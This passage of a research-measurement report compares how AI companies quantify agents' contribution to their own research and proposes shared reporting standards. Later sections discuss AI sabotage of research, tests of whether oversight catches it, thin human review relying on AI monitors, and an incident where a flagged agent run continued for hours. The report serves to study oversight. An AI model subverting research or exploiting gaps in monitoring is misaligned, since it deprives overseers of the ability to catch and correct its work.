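| OpenAI: 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day | Research organisation | Running time in most, but not all, agent tools | Earlier months | October 2026 |
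| OpenAI: over 60 agent-hours a day at the 99th percentile | Daily Codex users across the company | Codex only | Nothing | June 2026 |
| OpenAI: 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks completed without help | Research tasks given to agents | Successes, sorted by estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| Anthropic: eight times as much merged code per person | Anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months | All merged lines, whoever wrote them | 2021–2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
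| Anthropic: over 80% of merged code | The company's codebase | Lines that its tagging credits to Claude | Nothing | May 2026 |
| Anthropic: 76% success on the most open-ended tasks | Claude Code sessions | Clear successes that needed no corrections | Six months earlier | May 2026 |
| Google: 50% of new code | The whole company | Code that AI generated | Nothing | Early 2026 |

### Different people, tools and baselines

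At OpenAI, a "researcher" is any member of the research organisation, including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Kwa points out that an "active contributor" at Anthropic could be a salesperson who wrote one small program eleven months ago. Google's 50%, which Chan and colleagues cite from an Alphabet earnings call, includes code for products such as Search and Maps, so it isn't a figure for AI research.

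The choice of denominator matters even within one company. In June 2026, the heaviest 1% of OpenAI's daily Codex users regularly ran agents for more than 60 hours a day, or 7.5 agent-workdays. Across the research organisation, agents' total running time was only just catching up with staff working time, at about one agent-workday per human workday. Comparing the first figure with another company's average would greatly overstate OpenAI's relative use of agents.

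Other developers' figures are harder to compare. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its agent for designing algorithms, had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. This is an outcome rather than an activity, but it describes one project, not the pace of the company's research. Meta told investors in January 2026 that output per engineer across the company had risen by 30% since the start of 2025. The table has no rows for xAI or for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, but that doesn't prove that they publish nothing or that their agents do little.

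Public capability scores are available for any company that releases its models, even if it never describes its research. This makes them the easiest figures to compare, but they leave out unreleased models and can't show how much AI contributed to the research.

### Repairing a baseline

Readers can use arithmetic to correct for a difference in how companies report their figures if the companies publish enough detail. Suppose another company reports that its merged code per contributor tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's eightfold rise is measured from its 2021–2024 average. Its output per person had already reached 2.5 times that average by the last quarter of 2025, so it has grown since then by a factor of 8/2.5, or 3.2, which is almost the same as the other company's growth.

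The denominators may still differ. Suppose the other company counts only people who contributed code in the past month, and that their number rose from 800 to 950, while the number who had contributed in the past twelve months was 1,000 on both dates. Its total code grew by a factor of 3 × 950/800, or about 3.6. Because the number of twelve-month contributors didn't change, its output per person by Anthropic's definition also grew about 3.6-fold, which puts the company slightly ahead when it had seemed far behind.

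This correction requires quarterly values and both headcounts, which few companies publish. Converting currencies is easier. If a Chinese developer valued its agents' tokens in yuan, an exchange rate would convert the total to dollars, but a low total might just reflect low list prices. Comparing the amount of AI use would require token counts by model and one price list for both companies.

### Differences that arithmetic can't repair

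No calculation can make the two companies' success rates comparable. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. A reader might wrongly conclude from these figures that Anthropic's agents in May were more than twice as reliable as OpenAI's in October.

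Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, and OpenAI by how long they would take a person. These categories do not directly correspond, since even a well-defined problem may take a week. OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, whereas Anthropic counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly succeeded.

Differences in the mix of work could explain the whole gap between the two companies' success rates. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involve writing code to serve models. At those rates, a company whose tasks were 94% monitoring and 6% serving code would report 76% overall, while one with 19% monitoring and 81% serving code would report 35%. To make the rates comparable, someone would have to run each company's agents on the other's tasks.

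The age of the codebase matters too. In the study of 802 developers by He and colleagues, AI raised output much more in new repositories than in old ones. Google has code that is decades old, while Anthropic was founded in 2021, so AI's share of the code could be lower at Google even if its agents were as good as Anthropic's.

Companies also differ in how much compute each researcher has. Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive at two companies, but experiments at one wait much longer for chips. If the companies have the highest and lowest labour exponents Greenblatt considers plausible, 0.7 and 0.3, algorithmic progress would be 2.2 times as fast at the company with shorter waits and 1.4 times as fast at the other. Nobody outside the companies knows which exponent applies to each, and people inside may not know either.

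Differences in research strategy and starting level also make figures hard to compare. A company that concentrates on one large training run may merge little code and run few experiments. A company that is behind can improve quickly by copying methods others have proved, even if its agents contribute nothing.

Staff surveys have the same weakness. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are as useful as 100 without them, each person with agents is worth 1.67 people without. Anthropic's median answer, a factor of four, would mean giving up 75% of the headcount. Even in the same units, the two figures come from different questions. Anthropic asked people to imagine having no AI models at all, while OpenAI's researchers may have assumed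 that they could keep older ones. OpenAI also asked about giving up colleagues, which feels different from estimating output, as Anthropic's staff did.

### Why change within one company is more reliable

Consistent measurement errors distort a company's own trend less than its ranking against other companies. If a company's classifier always records 20% too many successes, its reported success rate will be too high every month, but the percentage growth in that rate will be correct. A ranking against a company with a stricter classifier would include the full 20% error. A company's codebase, strategy and definition of staff also tend to change slowly, so they too affect its trend less than its ranking.

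Figures from different dates are comparable only if the method stays the same. OpenAI used an updated method to compare October's success rates with March's, so readers shouldn't add these rates to the chart it published in September.

Anthropic's staff surveys show how much consistency matters. According to METR, four of 18 respondents thought that Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software around it. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 thought this of Claude Opus 4.6, but five had put the chance at 50% or higher before Anthropic followed up. The share rose from 0% to 22% if one uses the Opus 4.6 answers from after the follow-up, but fell from 31% to 22% if one uses the initial answers. Both samples are also too small to reveal a modest change.

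People still draw conclusions about one company from another's figures. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI's November account should make readers doubt METR's conclusions about Anthropic. Grendel1209 reasoned that OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should also be seeing large gains. OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as much AI as in July, and lines of code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

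This is a reasonable challenge, because similar tools should help similar companies. But it compares activity at OpenAI with outcomes at Anthropic. OpenAI could be learning more from each experiment, or a shortage of compute could be limiting it more. Its best model also roughly tied Anthropic's on Epoch AI's capability index in November, which suggests that OpenAI was also making progress. The experiment count is a good reason to ask OpenAI how fast its models are improving, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic.

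Rankings by capability score also depend on who released a model last. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the record in March 2025 with 144.6 points, and OpenAI's o3 passed it 16 days later with 147.1. The scores' 90% confidence intervals overlap, and the gap equals about two months of progress at the frontier's usual rate. A company whose next model is two months away can therefore look two months behind even if its research is equally advanced.

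### What common standards would require

OpenAI wants companies to share standards of measurement. These would have to cover at least four things.

**A shared list of tasks.** OpenAI and Anthropic have both drawn on Epoch AI's work, but OpenAI measures each kind of task in tokens and Anthropic in people's time. Planning could therefore count as a minor activity at one company and a major one at the other, even if both did the same amount. To make their figures comparable, the companies would need to agree on how to weight tasks as well as how to categorize them.

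Figures from different developers would be easier to compare with a common definition of research staff. Chan and colleagues would leave out people who build products on top of existing AI systems, as well as business, marketing and legal staff. These exclusions don't cover the engineers who keep the computing clusters running, so a company could report figures with and without them.

**Fixed reference tasks.** METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoids the main problem with METR's earlier trials. The design could serve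 as a template for comparing models from different companies.

The 1.8 figure measures the gain over an older model, not over working without AI, and it comes from one task with a clear score. It also doesn't measure how well a company's own staff use the model. Every company would have to use the same starting code and hardware. Anthropic warns that the speedup on its own code-optimisation test depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The tasks would also have to be replaced regularly, because companies could train on them.

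Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but scores on different versions aren't directly comparable. Each developer could run the same set of tests on its best internal model and publish the result alongside its own index. The choice of tests would still favour some companies.

Figures about code would be easier to compare if companies used common tools. Chan and colleagues mention a proposal by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, for a standard way to label AI-written code. Companies could also have the same judges estimate the human effort behind their code. Epoch AI used one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges when it estimated the work behind Codex, which limits the effect of any model's bias towards its own maker's code. An outside organisation could survey staff at every company using the same questions.

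### The Frascati Manual as a precedent

Governments faced a similar problem when they tried to compare national spending on research. In June 1963, experts from member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) met in Frascati, Italy, to discuss a draft by the British economist Christopher Freeman. The resulting Frascati Manual defines research and development and explains how to measure the people and money involved. Many countries outside the OECD now use it too.

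Under the current edition, an activity counts if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. The manual separates researchers from technicians and other support staff. It also distinguishes headcount from full-time equivalents, in which someone who spends half her working time on research counts as half a person.

Rules for counting research staff would change AI companies' figures considerably. Suppose a research organisation has 1,000 people and its agents work 3,100 agent-workdays each day. If 500 of the people do research full-time, 300 spend half their time on it and 200 spend a fifth, the organisation has 690 full-time equivalents. It could report 3.1 agent-workdays per person, 4.5 per full-time equivalent or 6.2 per full-time researcher.

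The manual developed slowly. It did not cover the social sciences and humanities until the 1970s, and the seventh edition came out in 2015, 52 years after the first meeting. AI companies could move faster, because only a few are at the frontier and their records are already digital. But they are competitors, and their work changes so quickly that a definition negotiated over five years could be useless by the time they agreed on it.

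The manual, now in its seventh edition, measures what goes into research and not how good the results are. Its personnel counts also don't cover AI agents. If a company replaced half its researchers with agents, the statistics would show half as many research staff and include the agents only as spending on computing. A version for AI would therefore need to add agents' working time and some measure of progress.

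### Industry-wide figures

Companies might accept common definitions and still refuse to publish the results. Chan and colleagues suggest four metrics for confidential reporting to governments, with only industry-wide aggregates made public: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and the capital share of research spending. Publishing only aggregates could also make companies more willing to report gains in compute efficiency, since those that lag behind would not have to reveal it.

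An industry average can hide the company that matters most. Suppose five companies are improving their models at 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.6 times their old rates, for an average of 1.24. If the fastest company speeds up to 2.4 times its old rate, the average rises only to 1.4. A feedback loop could be well under way at one company while the average makes progress look modest everywhere.

Aggregates also protect secrets less well in a small industry. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. If five report, each learns the combined total of its four rivals, which may reveal a lot if one of them is much larger than the rest. Statistical agencies often withhold totals that cover too few companies or that one company dominates, and many totals for frontier AI might be withheld under such rules.

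Industry totals make sense for subversion incidents or spending, where the overall scale matters. For acceleration, a government should see each company's figure and publish how many companies have passed a threshold. A statement such as "one of five companies has doubled its pace" reveals no research methods, and in the example it would alert the public to a change that barely shows in the average.

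## Putting a set of metrics together and reading it

A developer needs several metrics to know how much AI speeds up its research, because each one leaves out something that another can measure. To compare agent-workdays, lines of code and index points, the developer first has to make rough conversions, and the assumptions in these can matter as much as the measurements.

### A procedure in seven steps

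1. State the question and the decision that depends on it. "How much faster are we than we would be without AI?" and "Have we doubled our 2024 pace?" require different evidence.
2. Choose one metric of each kind: input, activity, people's productivity, autonomy and outcome. Add a measure of review to go with autonomy.
3. Fix the definitions, the baseline period and the method of analysis before looking at the results.
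4. Collect everything for the same group of people, and allow for delays. If an idea takes six months to reach a finished model, this quarter's model scores belong with the agent use of two quarters ago.
5. Convert the results, where possible, into one quantity, such as the pace of overall progress with AI divided by the pace without it.
6. Compare the results, and look for the cause of any disagreement before combining them. An average of an inflated survey and a noisy index has no clear meaning.
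7. Publish the range, the assumptions that move it most and the original numbers, so that readers can redo the calculation. If some evidence has to stay secret, list what it is, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic.

The choice of definitions can change a figure severalfold. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A developer that counted whole sessions would report five times as many agent-hours as one that counted only active time. A developer using a capability index has to decide whether to count an early version of a model separately from the finished one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) notes two apparent pairs of this kind in METR's chart of Anthropic's models. The versions in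 each pair were 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

OpenAI already publishes most of the kinds of metrics in step 2. Its November account covers agent use, code, experiments, a capability index, how researchers spend their time and their views on AI. In September, OpenAI warned that overall progress probably would not keep pace with its activity metrics. A warning like that belongs next to the activity metrics in a report.

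### What to collect first

Chan and colleagues rate how feasible and how sensitive each of their 14 metrics is. The table groups the metrics by those ratings.

| | Less sensitive | More sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to collect | Tests of AI research tasks; misalignment tests; compute efficiency; staff surveys; capital share | Number and performance of researchers; distribution of compute; permission lists |
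| Moderate effort | Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; researchers' use of time | None |
| Harder to collect | Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | AI's part in high-stakes decisions; defects in AI-produced work; incidents of subversion |

To track the extent of automation, they suggest starting with researcher numbers, the distribution of compute and the capital share, since companies already keep most of these records. To track oversight, they would start with high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and permission lists. Recording subversion incidents takes more work, and looking back for defects takes the most. The survey on decisions is a starting point despite its low feasibility rating, because a company can add a few questions to the sign-off it already requires for a large training run. The main difficulty is agreeing on which decisions count.

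Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare safety research with capabilities research, which they can't do with a company-wide figure. If AI tripled the output of the team that trains new models but raised the safety team's output by only 50%, the company-wide median could look healthy while safety research fell behind. Staff surveys and tests are the cheapest way to start.

How sensitive a metric is depends partly on how much detail is reported. A developer could tell the public that its agents can't change production code without approval, and show the full permission list only to an auditor. For the most sensitive metrics, Chan and colleagues favour confidential reports to governments. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to draft a reporting standard quickly, with independent assessors checking what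 companies submit. They doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough, citing the redactions in METR's assessment and a planned check of safety compute that was dropped from its scope midway.

Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders help by estimating researcher numbers and the distribution of compute from public sources, and by designing surveys and time-tracking software for companies to use.

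### An invented developer from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know how much faster AI makes its overall progress, and whether its pace has doubled since a baseline period when AI helped very little. It collects these figures:

- Its agents run for 4 agent-workdays per human workday.
- Merged code per person is 6 times the baseline level. Researchers spent 40% of their time coding before AI.
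- The median researcher reports an uplift of 3, in answer to a question about equally valuable work.
- Its capability index is rising 1.5 times as fast as in the baseline period, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.3.
- Its compute for training and experiments is growing at the same rate as before.

The developer also records an intervention rate and a review ratio. Neither converts into a speedup, so it reports them separately.

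The sixfold increase in code implies a researcher uplift of 6^0.4, or about 2.05. If AI code is twice as wordy as human code, the real increase is threefold and the uplift is 3^0.4, or about 1.55. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, these uplifts make algorithmic progress about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. Overall progress, which includes larger training runs, is about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The table repeats this calculation for the other evidence.

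| Evidence | Researcher uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 1.2x to 3.6x | 1.1x to 2.0x | 1.1x to 1.7x |
| Merged code, if AI code is twice as long | 1.55x | 1.27x | 1.18x |
| Merged code, with no correction | 2.05x | 1.48x | 1.32x |
| Survey, as reported | 3x | 1.83x | 1.55x |
| Survey, divided by 1.5 | 2x | 1.46x | 1.31x |
| Capability index, compared with the baseline | | | 1.5x (0.9x to 2.3x) |

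The row for running time assumes that each agent-hour replaces between 0.1 and 3 hours of human work, with a parallel-work penalty of λ = 0.5. The range is too wide to be much use. Dividing the survey answer by 1.5 corrects for how much programmers overestimated their own speed in METR's 2025 trial. Nobody has measured the equivalent error for answers about value, so that row is a guess.

The code count and the corrected survey agree quite well, but both conversions use the same exponent, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, the code estimate for overall progress widens to between 1.1 and 1.4 times as fast. The estimate also leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uncorrected uplift would rise from 2.05 to 2.4, and overall progress would be 1.4 times as fast. The index doesn't depend on any of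 these assumptions, but it is too noisy to settle how much faster overall progress is.

| The developer may claim | It may not claim |
|---|---|
| Its agents run for four workdays for every one its staff work | AI does 80% of its research |
| Its median researcher reports a threefold uplift | Its research is three times as fast |
| AI probably makes its overall progress 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, under stated assumptions | The true figure must lie between 1.2 and 1.3 |
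| Its models are probably improving faster than before, with a best estimate of 1.5 times | AI caused the whole acceleration |
| A doubling is unlikely | Its pace has definitely not doubled |

If the errors in the index are roughly proportional, there is about a one in ten chance that the true ratio is above 2 and a one in twenty chance that progress has not sped up at all. Both chances are somewhat higher than this because the interval doesn't cover the choice of models. The other evidence makes it unlikely that AI has doubled the pace, since that would take an uplift of about 5 by Greenblatt's accounting or 4 to 9 by Cotra's, and even the staff's own answer is only 3.

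If the ratio of 1.5 were exactly right, dividing it by an AI effect of 1.2 to 1.3 would leave a pace of 1.25 to 1.15 times the baseline. AI would then account for about 50% to 70% of the increase. Compute growth did not change, so it does not explain the rest, but new staff and new training methods could have contributed.

The developer can narrow the range most easily by testing how wordy its AI-written code is. The index will become more precise mainly as more time passes. If the developer keeps finishing models at the same rate, doubling the length of the recent period will cut the error in the new slope by nearly two thirds.

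### When the metrics disagree

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Activity up, outcomes flat | Low-value work; queues for review or compute; results that have not reached a model yet; ideas getting harder to find | Improvements adopted in each core training run, and waiting time at each stage |
| Outcomes up, activity flat | A new training method; faster compute growth; training aimed at the benchmarks; better choices about what to test | Small models trained with and without the new method, and scores on private tasks |
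| Surveys far above everything else | Staff counting tasks they would otherwise skip; bottlenecks outside their own work; enthusiasm | A small trial on fixed tasks, and separate questions about speed and value |
| Autonomy up, review down | Agents needing less correction; reviewers falling behind; AI taking over the review | The share of planted flaws that get through, and the time from a warning to a fix |

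When activity rises but outcomes stay flat, a single large project may be the cause. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier-Stokes problem. If all the agents ran the whole time, that is 110,000 agent-workdays. In an organisation of 1,000 people, this would add about five agent-workdays per human workday to the month's average, without necessarily improving a model. A developer should remove projects like this from the count before looking for a bottleneck. It should also check that its index is precise enough to detect the speedup it expects, since the invented developer's interval includes zero change.

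**If outcomes improve while activity stays flat**, the company may be benefiting from a method that others adopted earlier. nostalgebraist (2024) suggests this explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that was still running in late 2026. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025, which could be because Anthropic adopted the same kind of training later.

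Agent use was also rising at Anthropic, so activity and outcomes can go up together without one causing the other. Checking whether the slope keeps getting steeper would help separate the effect of AI from that of a new method, but that takes several more models, so tests on small models are quicker. A developer should also check for a one-time jump before reporting a slope. dprkay found that a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched METR's data quite well.

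When surveys give much higher figures than the other metrics, the gap may disappear once the developer converts the reported uplift into a speed of overall progress. The invented developer's staff report an uplift of 3, which implies overall progress about 1.55 times as fast. Its index is rising 1.5 times as fast, so the two results agree. An uplift of 12, as in Anthropic's informal polls, would imply progress almost 3 times as fast, still well above the doubling METR estimated. In the Redwood Research post on Mythos, Greenblatt is more interested in employees who have thought about the question than in an unbiased sample. A developer could interview ten such people about particular weeks of work and discount the tasks they would have skipped without AI.

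Anthropic fits the pattern of rising autonomy and falling review, since Claude leads a fast-growing share of its research while people read only about 50 flagged transcripts a week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that this is between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. The figure covers safety monitoring on Anthropic's most-used internal platform and leaves out researchers who read their own agents' code. With so few transcripts read, people depend on AI monitors to choose which ones they see.

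Companies have tested those monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who act on their alerts. They propose planting flaws in agents' work, as American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Suppose a developer plants 200 flaws, such as a hidden security hole or an unfair comparison between two models. Monitors flag 150. People correctly act on 120 of those and find another 10 that the monitors missed. The other 70, or 35%, get through, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 42%. The rate in ordinary work is probably higher, because people look harder when they suspect a test.

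The time to a fix matters because agents keep working in the meantime. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge of flags could cause much longer delays. If reviewers read 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flagged transcripts would take almost two years to clear, although a company would presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency.

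### A checklist for a published figure

1. Does the figure describe effort, activity, people's output, autonomy or the models themselves?
2. Is the comparison with the same company without AI, or with an earlier period?
3. Which people, tools and months does it cover, and was AI already helping in the baseline period?
4. Did the developer choose the definitions before it saw the results?
5. How wide is the range, and does it include no change or a safety threshold?
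6. If the developer converted one quantity into another, which assumptions did it use, and how much do they move the answer?
7. What else changed at the same time, such as compute, staff or training methods?
8. Who outside the company saw the raw data, and what could they not publish?
9. Would the developer benefit from a high figure or a low one?
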